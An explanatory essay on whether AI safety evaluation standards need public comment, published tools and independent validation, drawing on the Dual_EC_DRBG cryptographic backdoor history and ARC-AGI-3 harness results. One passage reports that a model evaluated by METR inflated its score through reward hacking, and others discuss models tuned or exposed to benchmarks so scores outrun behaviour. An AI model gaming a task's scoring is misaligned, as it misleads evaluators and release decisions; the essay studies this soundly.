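# Public comment, published tools and independent validation as conditions for adopting AI safety evaluation standards

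## What an AI evaluation standard is and when it counts as adopted

An AI safety evaluation standard is an agreed way of testing whether an AI model is dangerous or behaves badly. Companies that build large models test them before release, for example for skill at hacking, willingness to help someone make a weapon, or a tendency to deceive users. Some of the results appear in the system card, the report that accompanies a new model, and they can affect whether the company releases it. For years there was little agreement on how to do this testing. *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), described the "dearth" of agreed technical standards as a barrier to checking AI systems, perhaps most of all the large general-purpose ones. Several organisations have since begun to write such standards, and evaluators and companies have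 begun to use them.

One proposal is that an AI evaluation standard should meet three conditions before anyone relies on it. Public comment is a period in which anyone may read a draft and object to it before the issuing body decides. Published tools are the text, code, tasks, scoring rules and settings that an outsider needs to rerun the test. Independent validation is a check, by people with no stake in the result, that the test measures what it is meant to measure and gives the same result when others run it. Judging the proposal requires knowing what counts as a standard and when people start to rely on it, and neither is obvious in AI.

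### Evaluations and benchmarks

An evaluation tests an AI system on tasks or scenarios and scores what it does. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that people can compare systems. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes safety benchmarks as curated datasets combined with scoring metrics and aimed at situations that carry some risk.

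Not everyone uses these terms this way. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls a set of tasks an "evaluation" and several sets together a "testing run". A footnote warns that others call the single test a "benchmark" and the whole activity an "evaluation". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluation" for one test within an "assessment", a broader judgement that may also draw on interviews and company documents. These differences matter because a rule that a model must "pass an evaluation" could mean an afternoon with one dataset or several weeks' work by a team.

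Suppose a university team wants to know how often a model helps with dangerous requests. The team writes 400 requests for help in making a poisonous gas, sends each one to the model once, and has a second model grade every answer as usable help or not. The score is the share of usable answers. One well-known model gives 12 usable answers out of 400, or 3 per cent, and the team publishes a paper with the requests, the grading instructions and the score. The team now has a benchmark, but nobody else has agreed to use it.

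Even in a test this small, design choices affect the result. The team sent each request once, but a determined person would try again. If every request had the same 3 per cent chance of success on each of ten independent attempts, about 26 per cent of the requests would produce usable help at least once. The result also depends on the harness (the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory during a test and records its answers) and on the budget of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI cites a test of hacking skill by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the largest budget tried.

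### Process standards, test methods and thresholds

An evaluation standard is a document, with or without software, that a body issues as the agreed way to carry out or report an evaluation. These documents can serve quite different purposes.

A process standard covers how to plan and report tests. *Types of standards*, a page from the Croatian Standards Institute (HZN), defines it as a standard that sets requirements for a process to establish that the process is fit for its purpose. Much of what public bodies have recently drafted fits this definition. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduces a January 2026 draft of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's outline of a separate document on AI testing proposes a general framework and expressly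 leaves out specific prescriptions about methods. The AI Standards Hub, a catalogue of AI standards, lists an international specification on the quality of AI systems that also gives no exact metrics or thresholds, on the grounds that these vary from system to system.

In the example, a process standard might require testers to define "usable" in advance, state the number of attempts, and compare the automatic grader with human judges on a sample of answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends the last of these. Two laboratories could follow all three steps but write different requests, and so get scores that can't be compared.

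A test method specifies the tasks and the scoring. Electropedia's *testing standard* (2013), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines such a standard as one that covers test methods and sometimes related matters such as sampling, statistics and the order of tests. For the invented test, a group of evaluators would take the team's 400 requests, specify one attempt at each, name the grader and the harness, and issue these together as a shared protocol. The closest current example may be the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It expresses a model's capability as the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. METR uses one set of tasks, one scoring method and a small number of harnesses for all the models in a batch. OpenAI notes that when METR enlarged the task set and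 moved to new software, it reported the change and retested models. However, the method comes from a single organisation, which can revise it without asking anyone.

A threshold is the score that triggers a decision. Here a company would promise not to release any model that gives usable help on more than 4 per cent of the requests. A rough equivalent in formal vocabulary is the product standard, which HZN defines by the requirements a product must fulfil to be fit for purpose.

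There is disagreement over whether a technical standard should set a threshold for acceptable risk. NTIA saw an advantage in standards that explain how to measure a risk without saying what level is unacceptable, because they stay useful longer. It also doubted that technical bodies were equipped to settle questions of policy and values by themselves. The drawback, it noted, is that compliance with such a standard doesn't show the public that the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level, so separate laws or regulations have to set the norm and require people to follow it. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026), an essay by a law professor, takes the other view. It includes acceptable levels of risk among five components of an effective AI standard, along with transparent validation methods, and argues that those levels should be based on a comparison with what happens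 without the AI system, not on an ideal of zero risk.

NTIA's division of labour seems the more practical of the two for safety tests, if only because "the grader is wrong" and "4 per cent is too many" are complaints for different people to answer. But a threshold always depends on the test method. The invented model passes at 3 per cent, yet it would fail by a wide margin if the test made ten attempts per request, even though neither the model nor the company's promise had changed.

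### When people begin to rely on a standard

A standard is adopted when people begin to rely on it. This can happen when a body approves it, when a law or contract refers to it, or when companies use it to make release decisions.

Adoption traditionally means approval. The definition of a standard used by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which HL7 UK reproduces, requires both consensus and approval by a recognised body. The European Union's regulation on standardisation defines a standard as a technical specification "adopted by a recognised standardisation body", with which compliance is not compulsory. A standard can therefore be adopted in this sense even if it binds no one and hardly anyone uses it.

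A law can give a standard force. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The clause does not name a protocol, so it leaves open which documents satisfy it and gives some weight to whatever evaluators already treat as the state of the art. Contracts can also give a standard force, on a smaller scale. A hospital that buys a chatbot could require a score under the shared protocol from the example, and the protocol would then matter to that supplier even without recognition from a standards body.

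A standard can be adopted through use without any particular person or body deciding to adopt it. In a report on the statistics of AI testing, NIST analysed the results of 22 models on three tests, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, and wrote of "widely-relied-upon benchmarks". Research teams created all three tests, and people rely on them because others report results on them, although none went through a ballot at a standards organisation.

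Those three measure knowledge and reasoning. It is less clear how much safety benchmarks are used. Li and colleagues interviewed five safety benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that they often did not know whether anyone used their work. The participants in industry said that their own consequential decisions drew on internal testing, user logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks. Five people recruited through professional networks and social media cannot represent an industry. Still, if the pattern is at all common, it limits what the three conditions could achieve, because companies may be deciding releases with tests that no outsider has seen and nobody has proposed as a standard.

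Official documents can also gain users before they are final. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its July 2026 guidance on NIST's January text, which it cited as an initial public draft.

In the example, people start relying on the test before any body approves it. The paper alone changes little, but then a company quotes its own score in a system card, a rival does the same, and a customer picks the product with the lower score. The shared protocol comes later and makes the scores comparable. The release rule comes last, and from then on people who have never heard of the test depend on it for their safety. A requirement that applied only at a formal vote would not cover the customer's reliance on the test, and might not cover the release rule either, if the company wrote it before the vote. No version of the conditions fully avoids this problem,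 because researchers cannot hold a public consultation before every paper. Any workable version has to apply to a later, more deliberate act, such as issuing a protocol or tying a release to a score.

### The bodies that issue standards

Formal standards organisations such as ISO and the IEC work by consensus and formal approval. ISO and the IEC also run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. Government institutes such as NIST and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) issue guidance under their own authority. A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is open for comment until 6 October 2026. AISI expects that agreement between institutes on good practice will make their results easier to compare.

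Industry consortia, such as the Frontier Model Forum, are organisations that companies mainly found or fund. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) pointed NIST to separate Forum reports on risk thresholds, capability assessments, mitigations and third-party assessments. A newer venture, the Appia Foundation, intends to turn international standards into criteria that assessors can check. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a self-regulatory body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

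Evaluators have their own association, the AI Evaluator Forum. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted the AEF-1 standard, which covers the working conditions of an evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. AEF-1 is a process standard and contains no model tests.

These bodies overlap more than their labels suggest. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company as a participant in SC 42 and in a consortium that NIST leads, and as a founder of both the Frontier Model Forum and Appia. There are good reasons to involve companies, since few people outside them know how the newest systems behave. But because of this overlap, readers can only partly tell who wrote a standard from the kind of body that issued it.

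### Testing a model and testing a test

Third-party evaluation is the testing of a model by an organisation other than its developer, whereas independent validation is an outside examination of the test itself. They are easy to confuse because both involve outsiders and both respond to the worry that companies mark their own work. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". An outside grader would address the second objection, but companies could still write the tests.

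Recent political debate has mostly been about who should evaluate AI systems. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House document in which, NPR reports, they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Researchers NPR interviewed also raised problems with the evaluations themselves. Anka Reuel of Stanford said that the field had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said that it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings of the test. Adding more evaluators would not by itself solve either problem.

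A new NIST programme tests models on data that their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hidden data makes it harder for a model to score well from memory, but neither hidden data nor a more official evaluator ensures that the tasks measure the right thing.

Suppose an outside laboratory runs the dangerous-request test on a new model, honestly and exactly as the protocol prescribes, and reports 3 per cent. The company releases the model. Chemists later read all 400 answers and find 24 that would really help, because the automatic grader missed half of them. The true figure is 6 per cent, which is above the company's limit, so the release decision was wrong even though the third-party evaluation was genuine.

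The two activities overlap when an assessor uses a different method from the company's, which is one of the purposes the Frontier Model Forum gives for third-party assessments, along with confirming a company's claims and supplying expertise it lacks. Repeating the company's procedure would probably reproduce any fault in the original test, but a different method may well expose it. Something similar happened when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The first results implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The first estimate was about twice the second even though an outside evaluator produced it.

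## Public comment: what it requires and what it can catch

Public comment requires the least of outsiders among the three proposed conditions. They need only a draft to read and somewhere to send their objections, not software or access to a model. Public comment is also the easiest condition to meet in name only, since an organization can call almost any request for feedback by that name.

### What counts as public comment

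Public comment requires the body adopting a standard to publish a full draft, announce it, and give people enough time to study it. Anyone may reply, and the body must publish an answer to each objection. All of this must happen while the body can still change its decision.

NIST's procedure for cryptographic standards, which cover encryption and related techniques, has a version of each part and is set out in NISTIR 7977 (NIST, 2016). NIST posts a draft, announces it on its website and usually allows 30 to 90 days for comment, depending on the draft's size and complexity and on how much of it the public has already seen. It promises to post the comments, respond to all of them in public and explain every substantive change. If the changes are extensive, it may hold another round. NIST makes the final decision and can reject objections.

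The draft has to be complete for readers to find its flaws. The invented test from the previous section uses 400 requests for help in making a poisonous gas, and a reader of the full protocol could object that one attempt per request understates the risk from a persistent user. No one could raise that objection from a summary that said only that the test measures willingness to help with chemical weapons. Publishing the answers to comments also helps people who never commented. A hospital considering whether to rely on the test could see that someone had raised the problem of repeated attempts, and could judge the reply.

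One common practice, consulting only members, has most of these parts but not all. X9, a committee that writes standards for the American financial industry, drafted a standard on random numbers between 1998 and 2007. Outsiders could get X9's documents only by subscription or payment. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) quotes John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who took part in the work, as saying that "public review" of such standards was "not very public". Consulting only members isn't public comment, because it leaves out the people most likely to question what the members take for granted. It can still be rigorous, and members may be more expert than the average outsider.

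A body may also ask for comments on an outline, as NIST did in 2025 with its planned document on AI testing. This is a good time to debate scope because an outline is easy to change. But commenters can't find mistakes in a scoring rule that hasn't been written yet, so comment on an outline can't replace comment on the draft.

Readers who comment after a standard is released can see everything, but companies may already have built the standard into their products and so have a reason to resist changes. Comment at this stage works better as the first round for the next edition. In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, a talk on what NIST had learned from its mistakes, Kelsey (2015) said NIST planned to keep addresses for comments open all the time, since reports of errors and attacks often arrive when no draft is out.

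The hardest case is a body that collects comments and never answers them. The comments may well have improved the draft, but outsiders can't tell, and a few years later neither can the body's own staff. Kelsey said that NIST's authors used to handle comments however each of them preferred. This process deserves some credit for openness, but it doesn't meet the definition, because the body can overlook a serious objection without anyone having decided to reject it.

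### The argument and its main test case

The argument for requiring public comment assumes that outsiders know of faults the drafters missed, that they will report them, and that the standards body will act on the reports. If all three assumptions hold, comment before adoption stops people from relying on a faulty standard. The assumptions are independent, and a comment period can fail if any one of them is false.

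The history of a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG tests all three. It is unusually well documented, thanks to freedom-of-information requests and an official review.

Encryption depends on secret keys, which software usually makes with a pseudorandom number generator. The generator stretches a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of numbers, and anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys. Dual_EC_DRBG was one of four generators in SP 800-90, a guideline that NIST published in June 2006. This generator came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government communications but also intercepts other people's, so it could gain from a generator that only it could predict.

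The generator uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding one point to another. The guideline fixes two of the points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s. At each step it adds Q to itself s times, which gives the point sQ, and releases most of that point's x-coordinate as output. It then computes sP in the same way and uses the x-coordinate of sP as the next secret number. As far as anyone knows, working back from sQ to s would take an ordinary computer impossibly long. But whoever picks the points can build in a back door by choosing a number d first and setting P = dQ. That person can then reconstruct sQ from an output and multiply it by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the result reveals the next secret number, from which they can compute every later output.

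The generator drops 16 bits of each x-coordinate before releasing it, so the holder of d has to try 65,536 possibilities, which is trivial for a computer. Dropping so few bits also causes a slight statistical bias in the output. Dropping half of a 256-bit coordinate would reduce the bias and leave the holder of d with 2^128 possibilities, far too many to search.

NIST published the draft on 16 December 2005 and asked for comments by 1 February 2006. NIST's *Comments Received on SP 800-90* (2006) contains six submissions. The longest came from Entrust, a security company. An Entrust employee had presented the generator at a NIST workshop in 2004. Entrust made 37 numbered points, and a few came close to identifying both faults. It cited research suggesting that perhaps less than half of the bits in an x-coordinate look random, and asked NIST to take this into account when setting the output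 length. It also wrote that generating P and Q randomly was probably the best approach for security. Microsoft said that it generally favoured parameters that anyone could verify through an open process.

More detailed criticism came after the deadline. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST a paper showing that the bias was worse than the designers had acknowledged, although he called the practical impact modest. In May Schoenmakers and Sidorenko (2006) reported in *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator* that their experiments could tell the output from true randomness, and they concluded that the generator was insecure. They also noted that the draft supported its security claim only with an informal discussion.

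In June, NIST published the guideline with the biased generator in it. In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly how the back door could work. That November, Schneier (2007) told readers in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number and kept the generator in the guideline.

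The generator stayed there until September 2013, when newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had a programme to weaken encryption standards. Within days NIST advised against using the generator. NIST removed it from a draft revision of the guideline in April 2014, and in 2015 Kelsey described its removal from the guideline itself as still under way. By then more than 50 security modules validated under NIST's programme had included the generator. It is less clear how many people used it in practice.

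NIST's advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), asked seven outside experts to examine what had happened. Their reports were published in VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). Edward Felten of Princeton judged it highly likely that the NSA had built in a back door, and Ronald Rivest of MIT thought it almost certain. Bart Preneel of KU Leuven called NIST negligent but said he had too little information to decide whether it had been complicit.

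### Finding faults takes skill and time

One objection to the first premise is that very few people can find a serious fault in a technical draft. The case of Dual_EC_DRBG partly supports this. One of the six submissions on it came from the Environmental Protection Agency, which said it had no comments. When NIST (2014) consulted on its new procedure years later, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent a similar reply. The number of comments is therefore a poor measure of how closely anyone has read a draft.

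On the other hand, a draft needs only one or two capable readers, and this one had several. In his blog post *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013), Matthew Green complains that NIST left academics to analyse the generator from scratch, but adds that they did so with considerable success. NIST needed the help because, according to Felten, it had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time. Kelsey described a passage on the generator as the limit of his competence in an internal draft that Bernstein and colleagues found, and asked for someone to check it.

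Outside readers can also find the limits of a security claim. Brown and Gjøsteen (2007), in *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90 Elliptic Curve Random Number*, proved the generator secure if three mathematical conjectures are true. One conjecture concerns the dropped bits, and they showed that it fails when the generator drops only the minimum NIST allowed, so the proof does not cover that setting.

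However, the case doesn't fully support the claim that outsiders find what drafters miss. The drafters already knew about the back door. According to Kelsey, Ferguson had told the X9 committee about it in 2005, two years before the public talk, and NIST's staff sat on that committee. The outsiders mainly added proof that the bias was worse than the drafters had said.

Expert attention is also limited. Preneel thought NIST had published so many documents that cryptographers had grown tired of reviewing them, and that some documents had probably received too little scrutiny. Ellen Richey of Visa, another of the experts, suggested paying for independent review of complex or important proposals. This seems better than a longer comment period, because extra time doesn't help if no specialist reads the draft.

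A competition gives specialists more time and a stronger reason to look for flaws. In 2016 NIST invited cryptographers to submit encryption and signature methods that could withstand quantum computers. Over several public rounds, the teams and other researchers tried to break the entries. In July 2022 NIST chose four methods to standardise and kept others, including SIKE, for further study. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a secret key for SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core, and SIKE never became a NIST standard.

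The open process worked here because the attack came while NIST could still drop the candidate. But the design behind SIKE had been public since 2011, and specialists had studied it for years without finding the attack. A 90-day comment period would almost certainly have ended with no serious objection. A lack of objections during a short consultation is therefore weak evidence that a standard is sound. Competitions are also very demanding in time and resources, according to NISTIR 7977, which treats them as one method among several.

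Comment on a text can catch less in AI evaluations than in cryptography. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko could run experiments on Dual_EC_DRBG because the draft specified the whole algorithm. A reader of the invented protocol could object to the single attempt from the text alone, but could not discover the automatic grader's mistakes without the grader and a set of answers to try it on.

### Who comments, and who stays silent

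People who know of a fault may have reasons not to report it. Bernstein and colleagues write that two employees of Certicom, a cryptography company, had discovered the back door by January 2005 and apparently did not tell X9, though they described it in a patent application, along with a way of choosing points that avoids it. Secrecy can also keep a fault from being reported. In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, the Entrust employee who had presented the generator, where Q came from. Johnson replied that the NSA had rejected another way of generating it and that he was not allowed to discuss the idea publicly.

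Public comment can make it easier to speak up, for instance by allowing anonymous comments, as Preneel recommended, though it can't make people reveal commercial or official secrets. It also reaches people with different incentives. An academic who finds a flaw gains a publication, which may be why the most thorough criticism of the generator came from universities.

Another worry is that well-funded organisations write most of the comments. Three of the six submissions on SP 800-90 came from companies, two from government agencies and one from a university institute. Six submissions are too few to show a pattern, and the company comments were among the most useful. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that agencies tended to change final rules in the direction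 that business commenters wanted, with no similar shift towards other interest groups.

That result suggests that comments change drafts, but that some commenters have more influence than others. It may not apply directly to technical standards. Many regulations decide who pays for something, and firms argue for lower costs. But whether a generator is biased is a question of fact, and a proof is equally valid from a company or a professor. AI evaluation standards fall in between. A developer may have the best evidence that a test gives false alarms and also the strongest interest in an easier test.

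Comments from a powerful participant can even introduce a fault into a standard. In 2003 an ISO subcommittee circulated a draft on random-number generation that did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. Bernstein and colleagues report that it drew more than 150 comments, mostly minor corrections and clarifications, and that 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC_DRBG. ISO published a standard containing the generator in 2005. The comments came from national standards bodies, not the public, but an open consultation would have the same weakness if its organizers gave weight to whoever supplied the most text.

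The best protection is probably to publish comments under the commenters' names and give a reason for each change to the standard. Readers can then see whose proposals the body accepted and why. This was difficult to see at the time because, according to Bernstein and colleagues, none of the documents NIST published then identified the NSA as the source of the generator. NISTIR 7977 now requires NIST to name any agency whose employees designed an algorithm, even when it cannot legally name the individuals.

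### What the body does with the comments

Dual_EC_DRBG is the clearest evidence against the premise that the standards body will act on comments. By June 2006 NIST had heard about both faults, but it kept the generator. It included a method for generating other points, but the guideline recommended the original ones, and products had to use them to pass NIST's validation programme. Kelsey said in 2015 that apparently nobody had ever used the alternative.

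NIST later told VCAT's experts that it had made no further changes because the Department of Defense already used the generator and a back door seemed unlikely. Its staff admitted they had asked whether the generator had a back door, when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. Kelsey blamed reliance on the NSA's expertise, an editing committee that ignored or played down outside feedback, pressure within the committee to accommodate existing products, and poor record-keeping.

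The 1 February deadline does not explain the outcome. Gjøsteen's paper arrived after it, and NIST's online compilation of comments omits the paper. But Bernstein and colleagues show that NIST acted on other comments that arrived on 3 February and 31 March. NIST was still editing the document in May.

Requiring NIST to answer every comment might have helped. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another of VCAT's experts, found that NIST had answered questions about the generator informally and kept incomplete records. He proposed tracking objections the way software companies track bugs, and resolving all of them before publication. To properly answer Entrust's request for random points, NIST would have had to explain where the existing points came from. According to Kelsey, the NSA said it had generated them "in a secure, classified way". If NIST had published that explanation in a reply in early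 2006, cryptographers could have objected before the decision.

But NIST did answer Schneier in 2007, after the back door had become public knowledge, and said it would keep the generator. The published refusal warned people who followed the argument, and many cryptographers avoided the generator. It did not protect customers whose software used the generator by default, including a widely sold library from RSA Security.

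NIST's reforms followed much of this advice. NIST put the new procedure out for public comment in February 2014 and January 2015 and completed it in March 2016. Housley (2014), who chaired the Internet Architecture Board, reported that the board had urged NIST to apply its improvements to recommendations and special publications as well as formal standards. The final procedure covers all of these, including special publications such as SP 800-90.

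Kelsey said such changes might help prevent a repeat, but "mostly they're not enough". He put more weight on hiring cryptographers and changing NIST's culture and its dealings with the NSA. Most of VCAT's experts also wanted NIST to have more in-house expertise. Rivest suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers; NIST had only a handful at the time.

Bodies that write AI evaluation standards may face a similar difficulty, because the companies whose models they test often know those models best. If an outsider objects that a test is too easy and the developer insists it is fine, the body needs staff who can judge who is right. Without them, it would probably defer to the developer, as NIST deferred to the NSA, even if it published and answered every comment.

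## Published tools: how much of a test must be open

Some faults, such as the automatic grader's mistakes in the invented test, are found only when outsiders can examine the test itself. The second proposed condition is therefore published tools, but people disagree about how much of a test a body should publish. Publishing some parts does almost no harm, but publishing others can make the test useless or help someone build a weapon.

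### What a body can publish

The text of a standard lets an outsider check what the test is meant to measure and whether the instructions are complete, but it seldom settles every detail. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a benchmark of small puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. The designers set a minimum of six levels per game but explain the scoring with five, so a reader has to look at the software to find out how many levels count.

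An outsider who has the tasks can look for mistakes and gaps. A chemist who had the 400 requests from the invented test might notice that many of them are about the same easy step, or that some are for information printed on a cleaning product's label.

Readers need a test's scoring rules to understand what a score means. ARC-AGI-3, for example, compares the number of moves a model makes with a human baseline and squares the ratio, so a model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline earns 25 per cent for that level. A low score can therefore come from completing levels in too many moves as well as from failing them. In a safety test, the scoring rules also include the instructions for the automatic grader, which outsiders need to check the grader's work.

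A test's settings include the exact version of the model, the token limit, the number of attempts and the tools available. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that says its model refuses 94 per cent of harmful prompts on a known benchmark. To check this, an outsider would need the prompts, the scoring guide, the procedure for judging answers and the version of the model. According to the paper, companies typically withhold the prompts and leave out the instructions given to raters.

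Raw results are the model's answers, with a score for each. They let people check the grading without paying for a new run, which can be expensive. People can also use them to answer questions the testers didn't ask. For example, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, says humans can solve all of its games. OpenAI used the published records of human play to estimate that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

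The last part is the harness, whose code shows what the model received at each step. ARC-AGI-3 is an unusually clear example of how much that can matter.

### How the harness changes the score

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games with two harnesses. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

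A game can take hundreds of moves. The Standard harness treats all companies' models alike and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and when the history grows long it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. The gap appeared at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers:

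| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort on the Standard harness. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so differences of a point or two mean little. But luck is very unlikely to explain a large gap in the same direction in all six rows.

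The problem had come to light two months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, had an official score of 7.8 per cent, which puzzled the company because the model had done well at other games. OpenAI staff examined its attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). When they kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

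OpenAI wanted a higher score, so its complaint alone would have been weak evidence. But ARC Prize publishes its testing code and 25 of the games, so others can check the claim. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted part of the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that testers may use general settings available to every customer if they report the settings and the cost. He still ruled out any harness that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format.

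ARC Prize's tests before the launch support that rule. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. With one of them, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. A high score from a harness like that may reflect the researchers' understanding of a game more than the model's general ability.

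ARC Prize argues that its two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The second measurement usually matters more for a safety test, because an attacker would use whatever setup works best. Suppose a standard for hacking skill named the tasks but not the harness, and a company promised not to release any model that scored above 80 per cent. If the two harnesses affected scores there as they did on the puzzle games, the company could truthfully report 62.7 per cent for a model that scores 99.9 per cent in the setup its customers use.

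A standard could make scores comparable by naming one harness, but the harness would become outdated, and a newer model might do badly with it for reasons unrelated to ability. It seems better to require two labelled scores, one from a fixed harness and one from the strongest general setup available. If the test measures a dangerous skill, release decisions should be based on the higher score. ARC Prize now plans to report scores from both of its harnesses on its leaderboard.

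Labels are sometimes lost when others report the results. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage, and could correct it because ARC Prize had published the conditions.

### Why bodies keep tasks secret

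Publishing a test's tasks can spoil the test, though publishing its harness rarely does. One reason is that developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include published tests. Members of MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes benchmarks, wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2024 that this often happens by accident. The model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out.

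ARC Prize found signs that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had been exposed to its older benchmarks, which present coloured grids as numbers. During a test, the model's reasoning used the right colour for each number, although the instructions never mentioned the benchmark or the colours. This suggests that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material, but it does not show that the model had memorised any particular answer. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data to find out. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 transparency index in which no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

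Developers can also tune a model to a test without copying its tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple method in which a developer has a model generate tasks like the published ones and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains on the successful reasoning. After millions of such tasks, even an unseen task may be similar to one used in training. Withholding tasks therefore offers little protection if they closely resemble the public ones.

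Tuning can be legitimate. If a company trains its model to refuse the 400 requests about poisonous gas and the model then refuses every similar request too, the training has made it safer. Tuning becomes a problem when the score improves more than the behaviour does. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats this as a general measurement problem in which a score can diverge from the property it stands for once people optimise it. ARC Prize deliberately built and released an extreme example, a program that scores 100 per cent on all the public games by replaying human moves.

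The objection about hazardous knowledge is more serious, because publication could hurt people as well as spoil a test. In the invented test, a list of requests alone might be fairly harmless. But the grading instructions have to explain what a usable answer looks like, and for a chemical weapon that explanation could amount to a recipe. Although a body can replace a task that has leaked into training data, it can't withdraw a recipe it has published.

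### Withheld tasks and what a gap in scores means

One remedy for many of these worries is to publish some tasks and withhold the rest. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and two withheld sets of 55 each. ARC Prize uses one withheld set to test commercial models, which means sending the games to the companies' servers. The companies must agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize admits that some leakage is possible over time and calls this set "semi-private". ARC Prize uses the other set for a competition, and only a few trusted partners can see it.

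Having two sets also gives outsiders a way to look for exposure. Suppose a body publishes 500 tasks and withholds another 500, and a model passes 90 per cent of the published tasks and 80 per cent of the withheld ones. To judge whether luck could explain the gap, one can calculate its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one draw of tasks to another. If p is the pass rate on a set and n is the number of tasks in it, each set contributes p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root of the sum:

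√(0.9 × 0.1/500 + 0.8 × 0.2/500) = √0.0005 ≈ 0.022

That is about 2.2 percentage points, so the gap is roughly 4.5 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both kinds of task, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about once in 100,000 tries.

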